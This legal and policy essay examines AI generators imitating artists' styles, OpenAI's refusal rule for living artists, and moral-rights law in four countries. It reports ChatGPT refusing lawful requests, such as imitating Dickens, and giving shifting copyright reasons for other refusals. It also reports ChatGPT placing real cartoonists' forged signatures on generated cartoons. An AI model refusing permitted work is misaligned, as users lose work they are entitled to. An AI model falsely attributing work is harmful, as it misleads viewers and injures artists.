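OpenAI has refused some style imitation that American law probably allows. In June 2023 its deputy general counsel, Che Chang, told a conference in San Francisco that the company would soon stop users from generating works in the style of living artists, "even though it's not legally necessary". *OpenAI To Bar Users From Copying Living Artists, Atty Says* (Eslinger, 2023) reports that Chang was answering a question about artists' complaints. He said that some artists objected to training on their work and others to imitations of it. The new rule would address only the complaint about imitations, because OpenAI hoped to keep the option of training on the artists' work.

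OpenAI states the rule most clearly in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, published on 25 March 2025 with the image generator that made Ghibli-style pictures popular. The company acknowledged that the model could produce pictures resembling some artists' work when a prompt included their names. It said it was taking a "conservative approach" and had added a refusal for requests for pictures "in the style of a living artist".

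A few days after the addendum, OpenAI told reporters that it still blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*. The addendum's passage on artists does not mention studios. According to UTS (2025), OpenAI's earlier models had refused studio styles too, so allowing them relaxed the rule.

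It is unclear whether the refusal still applies. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for the model OpenAI released in September 2026, contains a rule on artists' styles. Both describe checks on prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images. OpenAI may have kept the refusal without mentioning it, because it built each model's safeguards on the same foundations as the previous model's. But an illustrator cannot tell from the current documents whether ChatGPT is supposed to refuse requests that name her.

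### Rules at other companies

Adobe has a wider rule for AI pictures that people submit to its stock library. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bans the names of artists, living or dead, from prompts, titles and keywords, along with phrases such as "inspired by". It also bans the names of films and franchises. However, the rule controls what people can sell through the library, not what they can generate. If a contributor used another company's generator, Adobe would usually have to rely on the contributor's account of the prompt.

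Unlike OpenAI, Midjourney embraced imitation when its chief executive shared a list of artists whose styles its generator could imitate. The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have less control. They can set licence terms but cannot check the prompts that people enter on their own computers.

In the most direct comparison between companies, the research outlet No Latency tested in July 2026 how five chatbots responded to requests to imitate named authors' writing. The table combines the image rules with the test's results, as reported in The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) and Keverenge's *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (2026).

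| Service | Living artist or author | Dead artist or author |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, pictures (March 2025 rule) | Refuses | No refusal announced |
| Adobe stock library, AI pictures | Bans the name | Bans the name |
| ChatGPT, writing (mid-July 2026) | Refuses | Complies |
| Perplexity, writing | Refuses | Refuses |
| Claude and Copilot, writing | Comply, with caveats | Comply, with caveats |
| Gemini, writing | Complies | Complies |

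The ChatGPT results for writing were out of date within two weeks. By 27 July, Ars Technica had found that ChatGPT also refused to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. A day later, its reply to Engadget was that it could not closely imitate Agatha Christie because her works were still under copyright. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had extended the restriction from living authors to all authors still in copyright. That does not explain the refusal to imitate Dickens, who died in 1870, and ChatGPT still imitated Shakespeare and Christopher Marlowe when Keverenge tried it. OpenAI had published no rule for writing, so outsiders had to infer one from scattered tests.

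These refusals show how quickly a company can change such a rule, though not what ChatGPT now does with pictures. They also show that a user may still get most of what they asked for after a refusal. *Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT declined to imitate John Steinbeck and then, unprompted, wrote a 750-word story about the Depression with "stark naturalism, economic hardship" and vivid rural landscapes.

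### A private substitute for a moral right

OpenAI's rule blocks requests to imitate the style of the artists it covers, which moral rights do not do in any of the four countries. If ChatGPT refuses a prompt for a dragon in the style of Karla Ortiz, she does not have to identify a copied painting, prove harm to her reputation or even know that someone typed her name. The refusal comes before the picture exists, so she has nothing to remove from the internet. The rule would also have met Hollie Mengert's main objection, which was that her name was part of the tool.

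The protection OpenAI's refusal gives artists ends when they die, as moral rights do under VARA but not under French law. Kim Jung Gi died three days before 5you announced a model imitating his style, so the refusal would no longer have covered him.

Artists also have no say in the rule. A painter who is happy for fans to imitate her cannot waive the refusal, which as written would apply even if she typed her own name. OpenAI alone decides whether to enforce the rule, and it can narrow or drop it without asking her. A moral right, by contrast, belongs to the author, who can decide whether to enforce it.

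A name usually triggers the refusal. In OpenAI's 2025 system, the chat model could decline a request, and separate software could block the prompt or the finished picture. To apply the rule, the system has to identify the name as an artist's and determine whether that artist is alive. It may mix up two people with the same name, or treat an artist who has recently died as living.

The artists most exposed are those whose pictures were common enough in the training data for the model to imitate, but whose names the filter does not recognise. Verma and colleagues estimate that a couple of hundred pictures can be enough, and many working illustrators have published that many without becoming famous. An illustrator the model has learned nothing about loses little if the filter misses her name, because typing it will not reproduce her style.

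A user can also ask for an imitation by uploading an artist's work without naming anyone, and ChatGPT accepted such requests in the experiment by Dinu and colleagues. OpenAI could check the resulting picture for a living artist's style, but the software that Su and colleagues tested made mistakes even with a limited list of artists. A check covering every living artist would miss many imitations and block some pictures that imitate nobody.

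Blocking names can weaken an artist's legal position, because a prompt containing her name can be useful evidence in France, Japan or Korea. If the filter leads users to describe her style instead, they may get a similar picture and leave no record of her name. The filter also benefits the company, because it is harder to accuse a generator of trading on artists' names if it doesn't accept them.

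An artist can do little if OpenAI's generator imitates her style despite the refusal. In its July 2025 policy *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, OpenAI asks people to report violations and bans content that infringes intellectual property rights, but a picture that copies only a style does not normally infringe any. The policy links to a form for public figures who do not want the generator to depict them, but it offers no such form for artists who do not want their styles imitated. Because an artist ordinarily has no contract with OpenAI about these refusals, she probably cannot sue merely because one failed. She can complain publicly or bring any claim she would have had without the rule.

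### Miyazaki and his studio

Hayao Miyazaki was alive, aged 84, when OpenAI released the generator, so the refusal covered requests for pictures in his style. It did not cover requests for Studio Ghibli's style, though many people would expect the same picture from either prompt. *ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images highlight AI copyright concerns*, a news report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described users as transforming their photos into "the distinct style of Ghibli founder Hayao Miyazaki".

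OpenAI could reasonably treat Miyazaki's name differently from the studio's, because a rule giving him control over the studio's look would credit him with other people's work. OpenAI instead defended allowing studio styles by citing the "delightful and inspired original fan creations" that people had made. This explains why users want the styles, but not why the artists behind them should receive less protection.

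ChatGPT did not apply the distinction reliably either. When The Decoder tested Ghibli requests, some produced pictures and others a copyright warning. The Decoder thought the warnings might be a quirk of the language model rather than a deliberate restriction. That is plausible, since OpenAI had said it allowed studio styles.

The exception also applies regardless of what a picture shows or who benefits from it. The White House posted a Ghibli-style image of a weeping woman whom immigration agents had arrested, although it did not say how it made the image. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a Ghibli-style portrait as his profile picture. Karla Ortiz accused the company of using Ghibli's name and reputation to promote its products. Her complaint is similar to her false endorsement claim against Midjourney and does not depend on how many people the style belongs to.

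The boundary is harder to defend for very small studios. Suppose an illustrator works alone and publishes everything as Blue Heron Studio. Japanese and Korean law let her claim authorship under a pseudonym, so she keeps her right of attribution when she uses the studio name. Under OpenAI's rule, a prompt with her legal name should trigger the refusal, but one with her studio's name might not. A better test would be whether the name mainly identifies one living person's work. This would protect the illustrator, but Ghibli would remain a difficult case because Miyazaki is by far its best-known director but not its only one.

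### Changing the model or the pictures

A refusal leaves the model able to produce the style. Developers can try to prevent this by leaving artists' names out of the training captions, so that the model learns from the pictures without connecting them with a name. This may be why some newer open models barely respond to artists' names. Unlike a refusal in ChatGPT, leaving out the names also works on copies that people download, but users may still get the style by describing it.

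Leaving out artists' names also conflicts with crediting sources, since a company that discards the names cannot later report whose pictures it used. In the United States, leaving them out might lead to a lawsuit, because the *GitHub* ruling left open whether developers may strip authors' names from training data.

Another approach is to remove a style from a model that has already learned it. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota and colleagues trained a model further so that using an artist's name moved its output away from that artist's style. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, though it can also affect similar styles. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham and colleagues tested several such methods and recovered the supposedly erased content from all of them. Erasure can therefore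 reduce casual imitation, but a company could not safely assure a court that the style was gone.

Artists can also alter their pictures before publishing them. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that cause a model to process it as if it were in a different style. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures should then learn the wrong style. Glaze's developers reported in 2023 that, in tests with more than 1,000 artists, the tool disrupted imitation over 92% of the time under normal conditions and over 85% of the time against countermeasures.

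Later tests were much less favourable. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig and colleagues asked people to judge imitations made from protected pictures, and concluded that someone with little skill could get around every protection they tested, including Glaze. The 2025 paper introducing StyleGuard, a newer tool of the same kind, also noted that earlier protections had failed against countermeasures and often worked poorly on models they were not designed for. StyleGuard may do better, but artists cannot update a picture that someone has already downloaded, while imitators can keep trying new methods.

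Glaze still has an advantage over the other approaches, because even an obscure artist can use it, and she doesn't need an AI company's cooperation. It may discourage someone who would otherwise pick the easiest pictures to copy. But it does nothing for unprotected copies already online, so it would have been little use to Kim's family.

### The objection that imitation is lawful

Critics object that style filters block people from doing something the law allows. Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* (2023) argues that giving one artist a monopoly over a style such as anime or grunge music would undermine copyright's purpose of supporting creativity. People also have good reasons to name a living artist. A teacher may want to show a class how two painters would treat the same harbour, and a cartoonist may want to mock a painter's mannerisms. A filter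 that reacts to a name blocks the request whether or not an exception such as pastiche or fair use applies.

OpenAI staff have made part of this argument. Joanne Jang, then its head of product, wrote that employees of AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. In Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described a move away from "blanket refusals" towards preventing real-world harm. The rule on living artists is hard to reconcile with that approach, because it applies whether or not a picture would harm anyone.

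OpenAI's published error rates do not measure how much lawful work the rule blocks. On prompts meant to reflect real use, its 2025 system allowed 99.3% of the requests that complied with OpenAI's policies. This figure covers all the policies together and measures how accurately the system applies them. If the living-artist rule required the system to refuse the teacher's lawful request, the refusal would not count as a mistake.

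Defenders of the rule can reply that a refusal by one company is not a monopoly. The teacher can paint the example, describe the style without the name or use another generator, and nobody can sue her. Creative Commons' examples are also genres, which OpenAI's rule still lets users imitate. The reply is convincing as long as companies follow different rules. If every major generator blocked the same names, artists would have something close to a right in style, without the exceptions and time limits that a legislature would attach.

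OpenAI could meet some of the objections from both sides by giving artists a form like the one it offered public figures. Illustrators whom the filter does not recognise could add their own names or those of their one-person studios, and artists who welcome imitation could remove theirs. The company would have to verify applicants' identities and decide whether heirs could apply. It would also need to publish the rule, which would at least let users and artists know when ChatGPT's responses broke it.

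## What the right of attribution can do

The right of attribution depends on whose name appears with the finished picture, so an imitator can usually avoid violating it by naming nobody. OpenAI's refusal is triggered instead by an artist's name in the prompt.

The table applies the four countries' rules on attribution and the use of names to four things a user might publish. The first three are new AI pictures in the style of a living artist, X, that copy none of X's works. The fourth is a copy of one of X's pictures. "Ruling" means a court has decided a comparable point, though never about an AI picture. "Inference" means the result follows from the wording or purpose of the law. *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026) is the source for one of the rulings, *Cleary v. News Corp.* (1994), in which a US appeals court wrote that the Lanham Act creates no duty to give credit but does protect against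 misattribution.

| What the user publishes | France | Japan | Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An imitation with no name on it | No claim, because it copies none of X's works (ruling: ZEUS, 2026) | No claim, because Article 19 covers only X's works and adaptations of them (inference) | No claim, because Article 12 covers only X's works (inference) | No right to source credit (ruling: *Dastar*, 2003) |
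| An imitation labelled "in the style of X" | No claim unless the label causes confusion or other harm (inference) | No claim, because the label does not present X as the author (inference) | No claim, for the same reason as in Japan (inference) | Usually no claim, because a seller may truthfully name what it has copied (ruling: *Smith v. Chanel*, 1968) |
| An imitation signed or sold as X's work | Strong claim, because courts protect X's name (ruling); possibly also a crime under the 1895 law (inference) | A crime under Article 121 to sell prints, if the picture counts as a work (inference) | A crime under Article 137(1), even online, if the picture counts as a work (inference) | Good claim against a seller under the Lanham Act (ruling: *Cleary*, 1994) |
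| A copy of X's own picture without credit | Strong claim under Article L.121-1 (inference) | Strong claim under Article 19 (inference) | Strong claim under Article 12 (ruling: Supreme Court, 2023) | Seldom a claim, because VARA covers few pictures and *Dastar* rules out the Lanham Act (ruling) |

Of the three imitations, the artist's position is strongest against a false signature and weakest against a picture that carries no name. The last kind is probably also the most common, because people type an artist's name to get a certain look but have little reason to repeat it when they post the result. Geddes notes that AI pictures often circulate with little or no information about where they came from.

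Artists have a strong attribution claim over an uncredited copy in France, Japan and Korea, but not in the United States. This claim matters most to illustrators who have sold their economic rights to a client but still want their name on the picture. In the United States, an artist might use section 1202 against someone who crops the signature off an exact copy.

### Signatures on pictures the artist did not make

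False attribution already happens on a commercial scale. In 2023 the New York artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 AI-generated images in his style for sale under his name on a marketplace for NFTs (digital certificates of ownership). The writer Jane Friedman found books on Amazon under her name that she had not written. According to Geddes, Amazon declined to remove them because Friedman had not registered her name as a trademark, and removed them only after she went to the press.

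Sometimes the generator adds the signature. In October 2026 Nieman Lab reported that ChatGPT was putting real cartoonists' signatures on fake *New Yorker* cartoons. In *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*, May (2026) shows one of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, with Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER", in the corner. LiFO's *Το ChatGPT βάζει πραγματικές υπογραφές σκιτσογράφων του New Yorker σε σκίτσα* (2026) reports that the signatures of more than 15 cartoonists appeared on such pictures. OpenAI restricted some prompts after Nieman Lab asked about them, but the signatures kept appearing.

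The laws against forgery don't fit these cartoons well, because they are mainly for people who intend to deceive, and a user may post a cartoon without noticing the signature. If the cartoon circulated in France, Loper could rely on the protection of his name, which does not require fraud. In the United States he might do better to sue OpenAI than the user, arguing that the company put his signature on something it sells. That would be a new use of the Lanham Act, but more promising than a complaint about style. The signature would also help him prove that OpenAI had used his work, because a model is very unlikely to produce "BLOPER" unless it was trained on his signed cartoons.

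### Greg Rutkowski's name

Greg (Grzegorz) Rutkowski, one of the five artists suing Midjourney over its use of their names, is a Polish painter who has illustrated *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Magic: The Gathering*. MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022) reported that his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release. The figure came from Lexica, a site that tracked over 10 million of the generator's images and prompts. The names of Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci had each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer. Rutkowski later said his name had been used more than 400,000 times, according to the BBC's *AI: Digital artist's work copied more times than Picasso*.

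His own careful labelling contributed to this. When he put pictures online, he added English descriptions, which help blind people and search engines. These descriptions also helped the model learn which pictures went with his name. Disco Diffusion, an early generator, then offered his name as an example prompt.

Rutkowski first thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name to see whether a piece he had worked on was out yet, and found pictures that carried his name but were not his. He feared that within a year he would not be able to find his own work online. He told the BBC that this would confuse people who were just discovering him. ITV News (2023) showed people one of his paintings beside three AI imitations, and most could not pick out the real one. This is weak evidence, since most people guessing among four pictures would also be wrong, but Rutkowski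 says even he would struggle to tell some imitations from his own work.

He and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. Dupré reports in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that someone then built a generator specifically for his style. He still paints epic fantasy scenes on large canvases, according to Creative Bloq's *While AI rips of this artist's work, he still uses traditional media* (2026). VARA might give him an attribution right in those canvases, but that right would not cover the generated images people find under his name in a search.

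A search engine matches a query with the words around a picture, so a page that says "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" can appear in a search for his name. Some users who put his name on their pictures may have thought they were giving him fair credit, but if the law had required that caption on every picture made with his name, his own paintings would have been even harder to find.

### Is "in the style of X" false?

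Whether a label naming artist X is true depends on how readers understand it. As a record of the prompt, it is true whenever the user typed the name. It may still be wrong as a description of the picture, as Hollie Mengert would probably say of the model that carried her name. Readers who conclude that X made or approved the picture are mistaken, but that claim is not in the label.

Geddes cites Jane C. Ginsburg's argument that a "Mondrian-style" handkerchief can suggest to shoppers that it is "a Mondrian" even without the painter's name or signature, and that a disclaimer may not fully correct that first impression. The argument is convincing for an artist as famous as Mondrian, but most viewers would not connect an imitation of a little-known illustrator's work with her until they read the label.

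A label can therefore be true and still harm the artist. It can fill searches for her name with other people's pictures and help clients find a cheap substitute for her work. Most of the rules in the table do not help, because they address false or confusing statements. French protection of a person's name may be an exception, but it is weak against a truthful label. Rewording the label to "AI image, not by Greg Rutkowski" would make it clearer to readers, but a search engine would still find his name in it.

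### Credit instead of a wider copyright

Geddes nevertheless wants Congress to strengthen attribution rights, partly because she thinks the alternative, a copyright standard based on market dilution, is worse. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office wrote that generated works can dilute the market for the kind of works a model trained on, even if the generated works copy none of them. In June Chhabria, a federal judge in California, made a similar argument in a case about books that Meta had used to train a language model. He reasoned that one similar book does an author little harm, but that a model can produce millions. Geddes calls this standard "substitutive similarity" and argues that it would threaten anyone whose work merely competes with an earlier one.

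She somewhat overstates the change. The judge was considering whether copying books for training was fair use, not whether a new book in the same genre infringes, and he ruled for Meta. Still, if an artist won a training case because the model had flooded the market with similar pictures, similarity in style would have decided the outcome. Her worry about human artists is reasonable if courts apply the same reasoning to them.

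Geddes's alternative starts by distinguishing misattribution, or false credit, from non-attribution, or failure to credit the source. If someone sells a picture from the model that 5you made from Kim Jung Gi's drawings as Kim's own work, his estate could probably sue under existing American law for passing off, false endorsement or false advertising. If the picture carries the user's name or no name, the estate has no claim. Geddes would fill this gap by making AI developers disclose copyrighted training data in each picture's metadata, which is stored in the image file. The metadata for pictures from 5you's model would record that it was trained on Kim's works and that Kim had not endorsed the result.

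Geddes would not extend the duty to human artists. She imagines that Kim had a long-time assistant, Inok, who learned to draw like him and sold her own pictures after his death in countries where nobody knew him. Geddes thinks the case for making Inok credit Kim is much weaker, and that a general duty to name influences would be unworkable. The example is also a problem for her proposal, because Inok's pictures may draw on Kim's work as much as the images from 5you's model do. Her best answer is that a company can list the files it copied, but nobody can list everything that influenced a person.

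That answer works less well for models that have learned from billions of works. Geddes suggests that the law could require credit only when one author's work makes up more than half of the training data. At most one artist per model could meet that test. Rutkowski could not, because his paintings were a tiny part of Stable Diffusion's training data. Geddes describes 5you's model as trained exclusively on Kim's work, but 5you made it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, so even Kim might qualify only if the fine-tuning pictures were counted separately. Geddes recognises that a threshold misses cases in which one output depends heavily on work that is a small part of the training data, and would prefer credit for each output. But that requires tracing each picture to its sources, the same difficulty that made the French credit bill so hard to obey.

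Putting the credit in metadata would keep it out of the caption, where it could make Rutkowski's problem worse. But as Geddes notes, many websites automatically strip metadata to make files smaller, so viewers would often not see the credit. If a website displayed it prominently, the artist's name would again appear on a page full of other people's pictures.

Geddes expects credit to send some customers to the original artist. Film adaptations send readers to novels in this way. *The Lord of the Rings* sold some 80 million copies, almost a third of them in the three years when the films came out. The comparison is weak because a film does not replace the book, while someone who has generated a cover in Rutkowski's style may no longer need to hire him. Credit is more likely to help when the buyer wants an original painting or a picture that the generator cannot make well.

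She also concedes that credit cannot prevent dilution. Hardly anyone thought Hayao Miyazaki had drawn the Ghibli-style portraits of 2025, and most people knew where the style came from. Accurate labels would not have stopped so many pictures from making the studio's look seem ordinary. She compares this to a brand name, such as aspirin, losing its legal protection once people use it for a whole type of product.

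### Would Congress accept it?

Bambauer and Woods expect Congress and the courts to reject moral rights over AI works, as they have usually rejected moral rights before. One of their examples is a 1988 federal law on films of cultural importance. Anyone who distributed a materially altered version of a listed film, such as a colourised one, had to label it and state that the original director, screenwriter and other creators had not taken part. Congress repealed the requirement four years later, although the head of the Copyright Office had recommended stronger moral rights for films. The repeal is an awkward precedent for Geddes, because that law, like hers, required only disclosure and let distributors keep selling.

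Bambauer and Woods also find that the basic American rules on authorship work against moral rights. When an employee draws something as part of her job, the law treats her employer as the author, so she loses the economic rights and an attribution right for authors would not protect her. French law normally treats the employee as the author, and Bambauer and Woods see no sign that separating authorship from ownership has made creative industries abroad less productive.

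They advise artists to argue from the monetary value of credit instead of an author's natural rights. They cite evidence that some musicians would give up part of their economic rights in exchange for guaranteed credit. They also recommend using trademark law, because the Lanham Act already covers false claims of affiliation. They think that if courts resist, Congress would find it easier to amend that act slightly than to create a new right under copyright law.

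Geddes defends credit as a way to preserve artists' incentives and help buyers find authentic work. She is less enthusiastic about trademark law because it mainly protects artists whose names buyers recognise, it applies only to commercial uses, and powerful companies could misuse it to discourage similar work. She would limit any stronger trademark remedy to proper labelling and would not award statutory damages or the imitator's profits.

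Bambauer and Woods are more persuasive about what could become law. Courts already know how to decide whether a name has misled buyers, and artists can bring such claims without waiting for Congress. But Geddes is right that this would help few artists. A trademark claim suits Rutkowski when a company uses his name to sell pictures, but it offers little to an illustrator buyers have never heard of. Neither artist could use a false endorsement claim against an imitation that carries no name. Geddes's disclosure rule would at least apply to such pictures, although it would not remove them from the market.

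### The federal bills

Neither of the two federal bills that Bambauer and Woods discuss covers visual style. The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, reintroduced in the House of Representatives in September 2023, would have required disclosures on AI material that imitates a person's speech or conduct. That version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The NO FAKES Act would protect people against almost indistinguishable digital replicas of their voice or likeness, whether or not the use is commercial. A bipartisan group of senators released a draft in October 2023, introduced the bill in July 2024 and, after it lapsed, reintroduced it in April 2025. It will lapse again unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

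The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, a 2024 bill that Geddes mentions, came closer to dealing with source credit. It would have required developers to give the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. Artists might have learned from the summary that a company had used their work, but the bill would not have required developers to put artists' names on the pictures. It lapsed in January 2025.

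Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* describes a Stable Diffusion user who generated a portrait of Rutkowski angry that everyone was stealing his style. If the portrait were realistic enough, the NO FAKES Act could apply to it because it shows his face. The bill would not apply to the images of wizards and dragons that other users made by typing his name.

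## What the right of integrity can do

A new picture in an artist's style neither changes nor uses any of the artist's existing works, so the right of integrity seems not to apply to it. The right's French name, *droit au respect de l'oeuvre*, fits this reading because, as the legal scholar Cotter notes, it literally means a right to respect "of the work".

An artist could argue that the imitator altered an actual picture, that training a model distorts the pictures it learns from, or that hateful pictures in the artist's style damage the artist's honour. A more ambitious approach is to change the law so that the right of integrity covers an artist's whole body of work.

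### Tintin in Edward Hopper's settings

A French dispute over hand-painted pictures shows how much an integrity claim depends on identifying a work. From 2014 the painter Xavier Marabout exhibited and sold pictures that placed Tintin, the boy reporter created by the Belgian cartoonist Hergé, in the settings of the American painter Edward Hopper. One reworks Hopper's *Office at Night*. A gloomy Tintin sits behind the desk, and a pin-up perched on it seems to want to console him.

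Marabout borrowed from two artists, but only Hergé's side sued. The IPKat (2024) reports that Hergé's widow and Moulinsart, the company that owns the economic rights in Tintin, brought claims for copyright infringement and parasitism in Rennes in 2015. They also relied on Hergé's moral rights. Mouron (2021) explains in *L’usage transformatif de Tintin “validé” au titre de l’exception de parodie* that Marabout had mainly taken the character, not episodes from the books. That was enough for a claim because Tintin's looks, name and personality make him an original work in his own right.

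The Rennes court dismissed the claims on 10 May 2021, ruling that the paintings were parodies. It found humour in the contrast between Hergé's adventurer, who has no love life, and the seductive scenes Marabout put him in. It also thought viewers would notice Hopper first and that Tintin was only "accessory". Mouron found it surprising that borrowing one artist's style should help excuse borrowing another's character.

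The Rennes Court of Appeal reversed the result on 4 June 2024. Prins and Visser (2024), in *Misbruik van parodie?*, report that the judges saw an artistic aim in the paintings but no real intention to be funny. Marabout had also made 39 of them over eight years, which the court considered too systematic for parody. It awarded a provisional €15,000 for infringement and €5,000 for parasitism, and barred him from using Hergé's characters. But it rejected the moral rights claim because, in its view, Marabout had not tried to humiliate the characters and his grown-up Tintin was a tribute to Hergé.

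Hopper's heirs apparently took no part. Prins and Visser wonder whether the heirs might have done better on moral rights, because Marabout took a larger share of each Hopper painting than he took from Hergé, and because Hopper's work is more serious. That is plausible, but their complaint would have been about specific paintings, such as *Office at Night*. If Marabout had invented his own lonely offices and lit them in Hopper's style, the heirs would have had no altered work to show the court. Hopper's settings did count against Marabout in the ruling on parasitism, where the judges said he had used both artists' names and worlds to promote his own pictures.

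Much the same analysis would apply to someone who asked an image generator for Tintin in a Hopper hotel room, but the defences might be harder for that user to establish. A painter like Marabout could now try the pastiche exception even if the judges did not find the work funny, because the second *Pelham* judgment distinguishes pastiche from parody, according to Lextenso (2026). A user who typed a one-line prompt would probably lack the human contribution that Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier think the exception requires.

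### Altering a picture the artist made

An artist is in a much better position when a user has a generator change one of her pictures. Suppose an illustrator paints a harbour full of fishing boats. A user uploads a photograph of the painting, has the generator replace the boats with cruise ships, and posts the result without her permission.

| Country | What a living author has to show | Her claim over the harbour |
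|---|---|---|
| France | Someone changed the work and she objects; her own judgment normally decides | Strong |
| Japan | The change was against her will and was not an unavoidable one | Strong |
| Korea | The work no longer has the same content, form or title, and the change was not unavoidable | Strong |
| United States | Someone intentionally changed a work that VARA covers, in a way that would harm her honour or reputation | Almost certainly none |

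In France, Japan and Korea, she does not have to prove that the cruise ships harmed her reputation. Quite small changes to a work can infringe the right. *Cropping photograph and omitting author's name may infringe moral rights* (Bercimuelle-Chamot, 2024) discusses a Paris Court of Appeal ruling about a photograph that someone had merely cropped.

The Tintin appeal suggests that the French threshold is less absolute than the table implies. The judges considered whether the paintings degraded the characters, and they gave weight to the paintings' quality. Hergé's heirs should have won on moral rights too if the author's side alone decided what was acceptable. The judges may have been more lenient because Marabout put a character into new scenes rather than retouching one of Hergé's own drawings. The decision offers users of image generators only limited reassurance, since the court was describing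 a painter's considered homage and might judge large numbers of careless pictures of Tintin more harshly.

In the United States, VARA mainly protects physical originals, and the user in the example changed only a copy. Even if someone painted cruise ships on the canvas itself, the illustrator would have to show how the ships harmed her honour. Smith (2020) argues in *Creative Destruction* that fair use should limit the right further when a later artist alters a work to give it new meaning.

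American authors who object to changes therefore tend to use their economic right to control adaptations. According to Bambauer and Woods, a Texas church performed the musical *Hamilton* without a licence in 2022 and rewrote parts of it to add Christian themes and anti-LGBTQ comments. Its author, Lin-Manuel Miranda, used the adaptation right to obtain damages and a written apology. That right is an effective substitute for the right of integrity, but an illustrator who has sold her economic rights to a publisher cannot use it.

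Congress has also allowed some alteration by software. The Family Movie Act of 2005 protects households that blank out objectionable parts of a film at home, and the companies that make the technology, as long as nobody makes a fixed copy of the edited version. The act infuriated film directors and shows how little weight Congress gave to their wishes. It would not cover the harbour picture, which is a fixed copy and not a film.

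Even in France, Japan or Korea, an integrity claim weakens as the generator changes more of the picture, as it would for an altered Ghibli still, so a user can sometimes avoid the claim by asking for a bigger change. If the user asks for a mountain village in the same colours and brushwork, the new image does not alter the illustrator's harbour picture, though the upload may still infringe the illustrator's economic rights.

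### Is training a distortion?

An artist could also argue that a developer distorts a painting by cropping it or covering it with noise during training. The developer has used the painting itself, so the objection that the artist cannot identify a work does not apply.

Getty Images, the picture agency, made a complaint of this kind when it sued Stability AI. In *Lost in Compression*, Malevé (2024) reads Getty's court filing as contrasting the agency's careful curation of photographs with a system that compresses and distorts them and produces grotesque results. Getty is a company, so under the traditional European account it could not hold moral rights, but a photographer could make the same argument.

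The argument is strongest in France, because an author there does not normally have to prove harm to honour. Wolters Kluwer's *The (forgotten) moral rights in the age of AI* points out that the EU exceptions for text and data mining do not cover moral rights. A developer could therefore be allowed to copy a picture for training and still, in theory, infringe the author's right of integrity by what it did to the copy.

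The same article considers authors who object to the purpose of a model. In its example, someone posts a photograph of a friend on Facebook, a company uses it to develop face recognition, and the police use the system to arrest the friend at a protest. The photographer's reputation is probably unharmed, because the public does not know the photograph was used. But the photographer could argue that the use offended their own sense of honour, since an Australian court has read that word broadly. The claim would probably still fail in Australia, which has a wide defence of reasonable use. Many other countries lack such a defence, and the article leaves the result in France and Germany open.

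The main reply, which Kim Jung Gi's family would also have faced, is that the public never sees the altered copies. An art student who paints over a Hopper postcard in a private sketchbook also alters a copy, but this doesn't affect what anyone else sees when they look at Hopper's work. Earlier claims that succeeded in France concerned more public acts. Bernard Buffet objected to the sale of one panel of his refrigerator, and John Huston's heirs objected to a television broadcast.

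Jenkins (2025), in *A Principle of Artistic Data Sovereignty*, accepts that authors have a personal interest in how others use their works, but thinks a claim over training would require "artistically" harmful output and openness about the training data. This seems right, because without harmful output the author is objecting to a calculation. If the output is a distorted copy of her painting, she can object to the copy and does not need the training argument.

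Even if a court accepted the argument, it would also do little to prevent imitation of style. The artist would win against the developer over the works used in training. A user's new picture would still not be an altered version of any of those works, and people who had already downloaded the model could keep making such pictures.

### Hateful and sexual pictures

An illustrator of children's books might object more to one racist cartoon in her style than to many harmless imitations. The honour provisions in Japan and Korea apply only if someone has used one of her works. She has a strong claim in both countries if the cartoon shows the bear from her books, but probably none if it shows a different bear drawn in the same soft pencil.

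Under EU law, a similar interest can limit parody. Jenkins notes that in *Deckmyn* (2014), the Court of Justice recognised that a copyright owner may have a legitimate interest in not being associated with a harmful message. This interest helps the owner defeat a parody defence, but the defence matters only if the parodist has borrowed from a protected work.

The White House's Ghibli-style picture of a weeping woman under arrest shows the gap between injuring an artist and altering one of his works. *AI Doesn't Paint* (Haidar and Jiva, 2025) describes the Ghibli trend as a moral injury to Hayao Miyazaki, whose films draw on Japan's post-war pacifism. An artist would understandably hate to see his studio's style used to celebrate an arrest, but the picture used no identifiable frame or character from Miyazaki's films.

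Fine-tuning offers a better test. Suppose someone trains a model only on the children's illustrator's books to sell sexual pictures in her manner, and advertises that purpose. He has used her works, and his purpose in using them harms her honour. A Japanese or Korean court might treat the training and the pictures as a single degrading use. That would stretch the provisions, and a court could still decide that only the training used her works. Her case would still be stronger than one against 5you, who trained his model as a homage to Kim Jung Gi.

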